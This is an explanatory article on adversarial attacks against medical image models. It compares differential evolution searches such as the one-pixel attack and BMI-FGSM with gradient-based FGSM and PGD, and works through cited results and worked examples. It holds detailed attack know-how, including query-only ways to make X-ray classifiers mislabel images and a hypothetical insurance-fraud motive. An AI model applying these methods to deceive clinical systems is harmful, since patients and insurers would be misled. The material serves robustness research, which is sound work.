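# Differential evolution attacks on medical image models, compared with gradient-based attacks

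## What are these attacks, and what must the attacker know?

A differential evolution attack makes a medical image model fail by slightly changing its input image. The attacker submits many altered copies of the image and reads the model's output for each. The attacker then chooses which copies to try next using differential evolution, a search procedure that builds new candidates from the better earlier ones. Most attacks in the research literature are instead gradient-based. They compute the derivative of the model's error with respect to every pixel and change the pixels in the direction that increases the error, so the attacker needs access to the model's inner workings.

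Researchers mostly use both kinds of attack to measure how easily a model breaks, but a real attacker could have a financial motive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that requires a model to confirm from a skin image that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could alter the images before submitting them and be paid for unnecessary operations.

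### What the models output

A medical classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers trained for the study, including one that sorts chest X-rays into "no finding" and "pneumothorax", which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The network computes one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.97 for pneumothorax and 0.03 for no finding. The software treats these as probabilities and reports the class with the larger one as the label.

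A segmentation model marks where something lies by producing a mask, an image of the same size as the input in which, for example, 1 stands for a pixel inside a lesion and 0 for a pixel outside it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) examines such a model and points out that an attacker has more ways to do harm than with a model that outputs a single label, because the attack can shift the predicted boundary or make the whole nodule vanish from the mask. The model can therefore fail partly or completely, and researchers usually measure how badly it fails with an overlap score such as the Dice score.

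### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The perturbation is the change itself. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $f$ the model, then Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, put two conditions on the altered image $x+\delta$:

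$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between images and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The second condition relies on the assumption, stated in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), that a change this small does not alter the true class. An X-ray that showed a pneumothorax before the change still shows one after it, so the model is wrong.

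Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how an invisible change can do this. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The effect grows with $n$, even though no value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The images in the experiments of Ma and colleagues measure 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 values. With an invented average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255 per value, the sum moves by about 5.9, enough to take a two-class probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly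 enough for much the same thing to happen in them.

### Perturbation budgets

A limit on the perturbation needs a unit of measurement. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three that dominate the literature. Take a greyscale image of only four pixels, with brightness values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale from 0 to 255, and alter it in two ways:

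| Altered image | L0 (pixels changed) | L2 (root of the summed squares) | L-infinity (largest change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 140, 250 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 103, 117, 143, 163 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

An L0 budget of 1 allows only the first alteration, and an L-infinity budget of 3 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel in a colour image once, however many of its three colour values differ.

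The two families of attack usually work under budgets at opposite ends of this table. FGSM and PGD, described below, usually work under an L-infinity budget and change every pixel. The best-known differential evolution attack, from Su, Vargas and Sakurai's *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), changes a single pixel, the smallest possible L0 budget. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) cautions that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and vice versa, so resistance under one budget is poor evidence of resistance under the other.

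Values of $\varepsilon$ from different papers can be compared directly only if the pixel values are on the same scale. Many papers divide brightness by 255, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest step an 8-bit image can store is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.007 in their best-known demonstration, which was also the smallest 8-bit step after their network converted the pixel values to its own scale.

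### Levels of access

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the target model, into four levels:

| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker chooses a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | Follows the gradient of the loss |
| Score-based | The output probabilities for each submitted image | Compares probabilities, or estimates a gradient from them |
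| Label-only | The predicted class alone | Searches along the border between two classes |
| Transfer | A substitute model for a similar task | Attacks the substitute, then submits the result to the target |

Differential evolution belongs in the second row. To rank its candidates, the search needs a fitness value, which is often the probability of the correct class. How the target computes that value doesn't matter. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) lists as one of the method's advantages that it also works on non-differentiable networks, as long as the system returns feedback.

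Score-based and label-only attackers get their information by querying the target, and each query submits one image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, note that a service may lock out a client that queries too often, and that some services return scores only for the top few classes, a case between the second and third rows.

Transfer attacks avoid most of this burden, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. The attacker prepares the images on a substitute model, which can be a public model or one the attacker builds. Zhang and colleagues describe how to build one. The attacker collects a handful of inputs, submits them to the target for labels, and trains a substitute on those labels. The attacker then generates further inputs that trace the target's decision boundary more closely, and repeats the process.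 The target's architecture is easier to guess in medicine, since most successful medical vision systems in 2018 were fine-tuned versions of a few standard networks, as Finlayson and colleagues observed. *When Background Matters* (2026) considers transfer attacks on newer medical models, which take an image with a text prompt and answer in text. It assumes an attacker who can reach the target only through its programming interface and prepares the images on openly available models.

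The term "black box" covers several rows of the table, so what the attacker actually used is a safer guide than the label. Finlayson and colleagues report that a "black box" attack cut the accuracy of their pneumothorax classifier from 94.9% to 15.1%, while the white-box version cut it to 0%. Their black-box attacker sent no exploratory queries. They ran a gradient-based attack on a separately trained model of the same architecture and used the resulting images against the target classifier, so the 15.1% shows how well the attack transferred, not how well a search over outputs would work. In their medical survey, Dong and colleagues call transfer attacks "no-box" and keep "black-box" for attacks that use a limited number of queries. Yet they class one-pixel attacks as white-box, although Su and colleagues describe theirs as black-box and its search uses only output scores.

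In principle, a white-box attacker can do anything the other attackers can, since anyone who holds the model can also run it and ignore the gradient. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based one fails, the failure comes from the particular gradient-based attack or from the gradient it was given.

### FGSM and PGD

Gradient-based attacks turn the machinery of training around. During training, an algorithm lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

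$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which has one derivative for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. The sign function reduces each derivative to its sign, +1 or −1, so every value with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. A single pass of backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes all the derivatives.

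An invented classifier with three pixels shows how the gradient-sign step works. It computes $z = 6x_1 - 4x_2 - 3x_3$ and gives the probability of pneumothorax as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the image (0.50, 0.25, 0.60), $z$ is 0.20 and the probability is 0.55, so the model correctly predicts pneumothorax. The gradient of the loss is about (−2.70, +1.80, +1.35), and its signs are (−1, +1, +1). With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the step changes the image to (0.47, 0.28, 0.63). Now $z$ is −0.19 and the probability is 0.45, so the label flips to no finding. Moving only the first pixel by 0.03 would have left the probability at 0.505 and the label unchanged. An attacker with an L0 budget of 1 could still flip the label by moving that pixel further, to 0.40.

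For a model as simple as this, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation the L-infinity budget allows. A deep network is only roughly linear around an image, so the direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

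$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls the image back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under an L-infinity budget that means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attacker usually begins from a random point inside the budget, and may restart from several.

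Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this and similar tests that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients.

On medical images, PGD's extra steps help most when the perturbation limit is small. Ma and colleagues attacked a chest X-ray classifier that was 93.99% accurate on clean images. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 16.26%, and 20-step PGD reduced it to 0.56%. At 1/255, accuracy fell to 1.90% with FGSM and zero with PGD. Despite its high clean accuracy, the classifier separated the two classes poorly. Its AUC, which measures this separation and is 50% at chance, was only 61.25%, so much of the accuracy may have come from one class outnumbering the other.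 Finlayson and colleagues' classifier separated the same two classes far better, with an AUC of 93.7%, and white-box PGD also reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Goals, success rates and queries

The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class $t$ in advance and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss computed for $t$. (The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints a plus sign in the targeted formula, but its text describes gradient descent, which requires a minus.) The distinction disappears with two classes, as in the pneumothorax example, but with many classes it can affect how good a result looks. Su and colleagues state in their abstract that changing one pixel pushed 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,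 into "at least one target class". An image counts there if the attack works for any of the nine wrong classes, which is close to an untargeted success.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers count only images the model classified correctly before the attack, while others do not apply this requirement. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues applies it for untargeted attacks. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 X-rays correctly and an attack causes errors on 45 of those. The success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%, and the remaining accuracy is 45%. Counting every wrong output after the attack would give 55%, because it would include the ten images the model had already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* explicitly adds the requirement to the procedure of Su and colleagues,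 so success rates need to be compared carefully even between two studies of the same attack with the same search settings.

A success rate also depends on effort, so Dong and colleagues plot it against the size of the budget and, separately, against the number of iterations or queries. Two models may both end at zero accuracy, one after 10 queries and the other after 10,000, and the difference matters for a hospital system that limits submissions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, calls success rates meaningful only under a defined threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

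### Reading a direction or comparing outputs

The three-pixel classifier also illustrates the other kind of attack, in which the attacker cannot see the weights 6, −4 and −3 and so has no gradient to use. Instead, the attacker submits altered images and compares the results. Raising the first pixel by 0.03 returns a probability of 0.59, and lowering it by the same amount returns 0.505. The attacker keeps the second image because its probability is lower, then tries another change. Each comparison takes a query and shows only which of two images has the lower probability.

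If an attacker can move each of three pixels up or down by a fixed amount, there are only eight combinations to try, but with 150,528 values there are 2 to the power of 150,528. Backpropagation gives the derivative for every value in one pass, whereas estimating the derivatives from outputs, by nudging each value up and then down, would take about 301,000 queries for a single step. This is why differential evolution attacks have often changed only a few pixels, so that a candidate is a short list of positions and brightness values. Because differential evolution only compares outputs, it has an advantage under gradient masking, where a model's gradient is useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples still exist.

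## How does differential evolution find a few damaging pixels?

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate perturbations and improves it over successive generations. In each generation, it builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and a new candidate replaces an existing one only if it does more damage. Storn and Price (1995) introduced the method in a technical report, *Differential Evolution*, as a general way to minimise functions that may have no usable derivative. Attacks on images build on the version described in Storn and Price (1997), a journal article also titled *Differential Evolution*.

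### One generation, step by step

In a one-pixel attack on a greyscale image, a candidate is a list of three numbers (x, y, g), which give the column, the row and the new grey value of the pixel to change. A colour image needs five numbers, (x, y, r, g, b), and an attack on several pixels joins several of these lists. The search begins with random candidates. Su and colleagues draw the positions evenly across the image and the colour values from a normal distribution centred on 128, the middle of the brightness scale. The attacker applies each candidate to a fresh copy of the image, submits the copy to the model and records the candidate's fitness. In an untargeted attack, a lower probability for the correct class means a better fitness.

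Every candidate then acts as a parent and faces one challenger. To build the challenger, the search picks three other candidates at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$v = a + F(b-c)$$

where $F$ is a number that scales the difference. This step is the mutation. Suppose that $F$ is 0.5 and the three candidates are $a$ = (100, 60, 200), $b$ = (120, 80, 240) and $c$ = (90, 100, 180). The difference $b-c$ is (30, −20, 60), and half of it is (15, −10, 30). Adding that to $a$ gives $v$ = (115, 50, 230), so the challenger sets the pixel in column 115 and row 50 to a grey value of 230. The program also has to round results to whole numbers and deal with any that fall outside the image or the brightness scale.

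Su and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign between $b$ and $c$. With the numbers above, that would give (205, 150, 410), and 410 is not a grey value. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because they print the same formula in their follow-up paper but describe the step as adding a scaled difference.

Because steps are based on differences between candidates, their size changes as the search proceeds. Early on, the candidates are scattered over the image, so $b-c$ tends to be large and challengers land far away. Once many candidates have gathered around a promising spot, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments there. Storn and Price contrast this with older evolution strategies, which draw steps from a probability distribution fixed in advance.

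Crossover, an optional step, mixes the challenger with its parent. In Storn and Price's scheme, each number in $v$ stays with a probability equal to the crossover rate, CR. Otherwise the parent's number replaces it, although at least one number always comes from $v$. If the parent is (40, 150, 90) and the random draws keep the first and last numbers of $v$, the challenger becomes (115, 150, 230), a different pixel from both the parent's and $v$'s. Su and colleagues leave crossover out of the one-pixel attack.

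Selection compares each challenger with its own parent and with no other candidate. Take an X-ray to which a classifier gives a pneumothorax probability of 0.90, with these invented scores for three pairs:

| Parent | Parent's score | Challenger's score | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 150, 90) | 0.88 | 0.74 | Challenger, (115, 50, 230) |
| (112, 47, 251) | 0.62 | 0.70 | Parent |
| (9, 201, 30) | 0.90 | 0.90 | Parent |

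The challenger with a score of 0.70 is discarded even though the candidate with 0.74 in the row above survives. If the search ranked all candidates together instead, variations on the best one could soon fill the population. Pairwise comparison keeps weaker candidates in other parts of the image, where the search may still find a better pixel. The tie in the last row can occur when a service rounds its probabilities, and the attacker then learns almost nothing from the query.

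The search repeats these steps until a candidate succeeds or the generations run out.

### Choosing F, the crossover rate and the population size

A larger $F$ makes longer jumps. With the same three candidates, an $F$ of 0.1 gives (103, 58, 206) and an $F$ of 0.9 gives (127, 42, 254). Storn and Price suggest starting at 0.5, and in their experience values below 0.4 or above 1 work only occasionally. At a crossover rate of 1.0, the challenger takes nothing from its parent. Storn and Price suggest 0.1 as a first choice for this rate, though it can be worth trying 0.9 or 1.0 before that to see whether a quick solution exists.

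Storn and Price's rule of thumb is to use five to ten times as many candidates as there are numbers in each candidate, which gives 15 to 30 candidates for one grey pixel and 25 to 50 for one colour pixel. Su and colleagues used 400, which covers the image far better at the start but requires 400 queries in every generation. By the same rule, a candidate that listed a separate change for each of 50,176 pixels would need a population of at least 250,000, so listing pixel changes individually suits attacks on a few pixels.

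If the population gathers too early around a poor solution, Storn and Price advise raising $F$, the population size or both. Their shorthand for variants is still in use. DE/rand/1/bin, their basic version, starts each mutation from a random candidate, adds one difference and decides the crossover of each number independently. Variants with "best" in the name start from the best candidate found so far, which speeds up the search but makes it more likely to get stuck.

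### What the search costs in queries

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, and each can take 256 values, so a one-pixel attack has 12,845,056 possible combinations of position and value. With a population of 100, differential evolution uses 100 queries to score the initial candidates and 100 more in each generation. Over 100 generations it makes at most 10,100 queries, which test less than 0.08% of the combinations. A colour image has about 842 billion combinations, but the limit on queries is the same.

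The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of differential evolution, because an attacker could also shorten the exhaustive search. Trying only black and white at every position of the greyscale image would take 100,352 queries, about ten times the budget of the evolutionary search.

Su and colleagues allowed each search 100 generations of 400 candidates, or 40,000 evaluations, not counting the 400 initial candidates. Most successful searches ended sooner. The average was between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on their three CIFAR-10 networks, and 25,600 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of their CIFAR-10 experiments targeted one wrong class at a time, so testing whether an image could be misclassified as any of the nine wrong classes took nine searches, with a combined limit of 360,000 evaluations.

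### Results of the one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues report two sets of CIFAR-10 results, and the choice between them matters a great deal. The 68.36% in their abstract is the average over three convolutional networks on images from the data-science site Kaggle. The Kaggle test set contains 300,000 images, many of them rotated, clipped, blurred or sprinkled with bad pixels by a procedure that Kaggle did not publish. The researchers attacked 500 of these images per network, treated the network's own prediction as the true label and so included images that it had misclassified. They then repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, this time using only images that the network classified correctly. The success rates fell by half or more:

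| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random search | Original CIFAR-10, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The researchers suggest that the networks resist better on the original images because they classify those images more accurately and confidently. The lower figures better indicate how often one pixel makes a correct classifier fail. Su and colleagues claim in the caption to one comparison of methods that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", although the success rates in that comparison are 35.20% and 31.40%. The higher figure has also spread more widely. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, quote "up to 68% on CIFAR-10" without noting that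 the success rate was lower on the original images.

Making a model predict a chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class. On the original images, the targeted attack succeeded in only 3.56% to 6.00% of attempts, although it used a smaller population of 300 and half as many generations. Some pairs of classes lie closer together than others. For instance, the attack turned cats into dogs far more easily than into automobiles.

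The random search in the table tried random pixels with random colours. Differential evolution beat it on all three networks, by 48 percentage points on VGG16, but the paper is inconsistent about how many tries the random search had. It states that the random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If the first figure is right, differential evolution had hundreds of times as many queries, and part of its lead may come from the extra tries. Either way, random changes fooled two of the networks on more than 40% of the Kaggle images, so damaging pixels cannot have been rare there.

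On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet using 150 images of 227 by 227 pixels, close to the size that many medical classifiers take. Altering one pixel changed the predicted label for 16.04% of them. The results table and abstract give the average probability of the winning wrong class as 22.91%, but the discussion gives 5.53%, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. Morshed and colleagues attribute the lower success rate than on CIFAR-10 to the larger and richer images, but the searches also differed. The ImageNet attack ran one untargeted search per image, while the CIFAR-10 attack ran nine targeted ones. It also kept the same evaluation limit for a search space about 50 times as large, so a longer search might have succeeded on more images.

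### Five pixels and different settings

In a follow-up from 2018, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, the same three researchers allowed five pixels to change and tested how much the settings matter. A one-pixel attack may be conspicuous, since it puts the whole change in one place. In the original study the altered pixel moved by 123 to 158 brightness levels per colour channel on average, out of a possible 255. The follow-up therefore added a penalty for large changes to the fitness:

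$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P + 0.75\,C, \qquad C = \frac{R+G+B}{256}$$

$P$ is the probability of the original class, and $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the average changes to the altered pixels in each colour channel. The weights also limit how large a useful change can be. An unchanged image that the network classifies with complete confidence has a fitness of 0.25, so a perturbation that reduces $P$ to zero is an improvement only if $0.75\,C$ is below 0.25. This allows an average change of up to about 28 levels per channel.

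The researchers first varied $F$ on the all convolutional network. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average change grew from 20.32 to 25.71 levels. They then kept $F$ at 0.5 and tried nine combinations of crossover rates, with one rate for pixel positions and another for colours, so that a position always passed from parent to child as a whole. The success rates ranged from 70.86% to 72.29%. With about 500 images, a rate near 71% has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points, so these results give no reason to prefer any of the nine combinations. The researchers concluded that crossover did not help, and suggested that a damaging pixel needs both its particular position and its particular colour.

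The follow-up paper defines the crossover rate as the probability of taking the parent's values, which is the opposite of Storn and Price's definition. A rate of 0.1 therefore almost switches crossover off, and corresponds to about 0.9 in Storn and Price's notation.

With crossover almost off, the two values of $F$ gave these results on four networks, the last of them trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Success with F = 0.1 | Average change | Success with F = 0.5 | Average change |
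|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 71.86% | 20.44 levels | 72.29% | 24.64 levels |
| Network in Network | 77.64% | 14.76 levels | 78.24% | 18.99 levels |
| VGG16 | 56.49% | 22.98 levels | 61.28% | 24.62 levels |
| AlexNet | 31.87% | 2.36 levels | 26.69% | 6.19 levels |

The smaller $F$ always gave smaller changes, and on AlexNet it also succeeded more often. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the abstract combines the higher success rates for $F$ = 0.5 with the smaller changes for $F$ = 0.1, although no single attack achieved both. The success rates measure how often the attack changed the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

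The penalty made the attack less visible but increased the computation it needed. The search was supposed to stop when the fitness fell below 0.007, but an average change of 20 levels per channel adds about 0.18 by itself. The searches therefore typically used all 40,000 evaluations.

### Why one pixel can matter

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is that many tiny changes add up. Su and colleagues argue that their results show this accumulation may not be necessary. Their attack makes one large change, and the network's structure spreads the effects.

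A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input, often 3 by 3 values. A single changed pixel can therefore alter 9 positions in the output of the first such layer, 25 after a second and 49 after a third. An output's receptive field is the part of the original image that can influence it. In a deep network, the receptive fields of the last layers may cover most or all of the image.

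Vargas and Su showed this spread with propagation maps in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. They ran the original and altered images through ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and calculated the difference between the two outputs at each layer. One version of the map shows the largest difference across the layer's filters at each position. In a successful attack, the change began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

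However, an attack can fail even when the change spreads through the network. When Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel so that the attack failed, the change sometimes faded before the last layer, but in other cases it spread as strongly as in a successful attack. One of these strongly spreading failures lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, while another lowered it only from 100% to 99%. The average maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also similar, except that the failures lay further from the centre of the image and spread more evenly. The outcome probably depends on whether the disturbance reaches features that separate the correct class from another, which the maps do not measure.

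The researchers then tested how much the exact position matters. They took each successful perturbation and applied the same change to a random pixel, or to a random one of the eight neighbours of the original pixel:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The original attack's 33% in the ResNet column is a share of all 5,000 images, but the description of the experiment implies that the other rows count only images on which the original attack had succeeded. If so, about two thirds of the perturbations stopped working when they moved by one pixel, although the column can give the impression that the move made almost no difference. They were still roughly seven to ten times as likely to work one pixel away as at a random position.

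Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than individual pixels, since neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same outputs. That would also help explain why differential evolution works on this problem. Because damaging pixels cluster, small steps from a good candidate have a fair chance of finding another. If they were scattered without any pattern, the search would do little better than random guessing.

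### Does the search find the global optimum?

Su and colleagues list a "higher probability of finding global optima" as an advantage of differential evolution, and the five-pixel paper repeats the claim. For a one-pixel attack, the global optimum is the change that lowers the fitness most, out of the millions possible. A local optimum is a change that no small adjustment improves, although a better one exists elsewhere in the image. Su and colleagues argue that a diverse population is less likely to get trapped at a local optimum than gradient descent or a greedy search, which follow a single candidate. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by searching an image exhaustively and checking whether differential evolution had found the best change.

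Differential evolution's reputation began with benchmark tests. Storn and Price first compared it with two versions of simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. They ran each method 20 times on each of nine mathematical functions with known minima. Only differential evolution found every global minimum. In a later test against a gradient search with added random disturbances, it found the minimum in all 1,000 runs on each function.

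These are strong results for the functions tested, which had at most 100 variables and included several with many local minima. However, Storn and Price tuned each method's settings to each function in the first comparison, and took the gradient search's figures from an earlier publication. An attacker cannot tune the settings so freely, because every trial run uses queries and the best possible score is unknown. The 1997 article does not prove mathematically that differential evolution converges, though Storn and Price call for such a proof.

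*A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (2025) concludes that basic differential evolution is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum, but that a modified version can be under particular settings. *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) argues that when an evolutionary algorithm's candidates converge on one point, that point may not even be a local optimum. It also cautions that good scores on standard benchmark functions are weak evidence of a strong global search.

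The mutation formula shows how a search can get stuck. If every surviving candidate lies in column 115, then $b-c$ is zero in that coordinate, so mutation can only produce challengers in column 115. Crossover does not help, since the parents are in that column too. If the best pixel is in column 30, the search can no longer reach it.

A population that is still spread out can also stop improving. With 100 candidates and no crossover, each parent has 941,094 possible challengers, one for each ordered choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the other 99. If no parent has a challenger with a better score, the population will never change, however many queries the attacker makes. *UDE-III* (2024), which proposes an improved version of the algorithm, calls stagnation a well-known problem and describes several attempted remedies. One of them gives more chances to candidates that are still improving than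 to those that have stalled.

Differential evolution isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum. This matters less to an attacker, who can use any pixel that flips the label, than to someone testing a model, because a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging pixel exists. The reported success rates are therefore minimum estimates of how many images are vulnerable to a change of that size. Su and colleagues expected that more generations or a larger population would raise their rates.

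They also suggested that a more advanced evolutionary method might do better, and later researchers have tried many alternatives. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and similar attacks published up to February 2026, including some on medical images. Differential evolution was the most common optimiser. They take this as evidence that it is widely used, not that it is superior, because the studies used different datasets, networks and test procedures. They report that one later attack, OPPSLA, needs a third as many queries, and that another, RISOPA, runs 57 times faster, though RISOPA needs partial access to the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks. They found almost no standardised measurements on vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

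## Can differential evolution search for a change to the whole image?

A candidate in a one-pixel attack contains three to five numbers, but one that can change every value of a 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528. A population of a few hundred covers almost none of that space. Without crossover or clipping, every challenger is a combination of existing candidates, so a population of 100 stays within a 99-dimensional slice of the space. Crossover lets the search leave the slice, but only by mixing numbers at random. The model also scores the altered image as a whole, so it is unclear which changes helped and which hurt.

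In the invented linear model, shifting every value by 1/255 in the right direction moved the sum by 5.9 and lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. If an attacker picks the directions at random, about half are wrong and the effects nearly cancel. The sum then typically moves by only 0.015, if all the weights are the same size. The best of 100 random candidates would have about 50.3% of the directions right and would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.948.

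An attacker with a poor estimate of the gradient can make up for it with a larger perturbation. If only 55% of the directions are right, the perturbation has a tenth of its full effect, but a shift of 5/255 instead of 1/255 is then enough to flip the label.

### Searching all the pixel values directly

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) tested four versions of differential evolution and several other search methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, allowing each method to change every value in an image. Each method had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 iterations, or up to about 250,000 evaluations per run.

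On CIFAR-10, the size of the allowed change mattered most. At an L-infinity limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, every method largely failed. With no penalty on the size of the perturbation, standard differential evolution succeeded in 2.60% of attacks, and JADE, a version that adapts its own settings, in 1.30%. These successes came at the start of a run, when the candidates were still random, so the search did not produce them. At limits of 0.1 and 0.2, most methods changed the label of most images, but a limit of 0.1 lets every value move by about 25 levels.

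Zarzecki and Arabas also ran a simple local search many times on the same image, and the runs ended with different successful perturbations. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find one particular solution in the 150,528-dimensional search space, although finding any that works is still hard within a tight limit.

### Evolving signs instead of pixel values

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so an attacker who could guess enough of the signs could take FGSM-like steps without a gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in an attack called BMI-FGSM, short for black-box momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. Each candidate is a matrix of the same size as the image, so it still has 150,528 entries, but each entry can only be +1 or −1.

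Mutation uses the usual formula and then keeps only the sign of the result:

$$v = \mathrm{sign}\big(a + F(b-c)\big)$$

Lin and colleagues set $F$ to 1, which reduces the formula to a simple rule. Where $b$ and $c$ agree, $v$ takes its sign from $a$. Where they differ, $v$ takes its sign from $b$. For five image values, this might give:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
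| a | + | + | − | − | + |
| b | + | − | + | − | − |
| c | + | + | + | − | + |
| v | + | − | − | − | − |

Any $F$ above 0.5 gives the same result, so $F$ no longer controls the length of the jump. Crossover then keeps each sign in $v$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the parent's sign.

To score a candidate, the attacker multiplies its signs by a trial distance, adds them to the image and submits the result to the model. The fitness is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes, so a negative value means the model misclassifies the image. After a set number of generations, the attacker moves the image a small step in the direction of the best candidate and starts a new round from there. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used 100 candidates, 100 generations per round and up to 20 rounds, with steps of 0.01 and a total limit of 0.2.

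The attack needed two additions to work on larger images. The first is a trial distance longer than the actual step. In the first round, the attacker tests candidates at the full distance of 0.2 but moves the image by only 0.01. In the second round, the trial distance is 0.19, and it keeps shrinking so that the total change to the image never exceeds the budget. Lin and colleagues argue that a search using only short trial steps can get trapped in a local optimum.

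The second addition carries the best 20 candidates into the next round and replaces the other 80 with random ones. This replaces the momentum used in MI-FGSM, the white-box version of the attack, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones. The random candidates also bring back signs that the whole population has lost, which mutation and crossover cannot do.

Lin and colleagues removed each part in turn and attacked VGG16 on ImageNet:

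| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full BMI-FGSM | 98.6% |
| Trial distance equal to the step | 70.3% |
| No candidates carried over | 0% |
| Population of altered images instead of signs | 63.5% |

The zero suggests that one round is too short to learn much about the gradient from a random start, so the attack works only if it accumulates information over many rounds. The last row tests evolving signs most directly, but the rest of the method was designed for signs and may not have suited altered images.

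### How close does BMI-FGSM come to a white-box attack?

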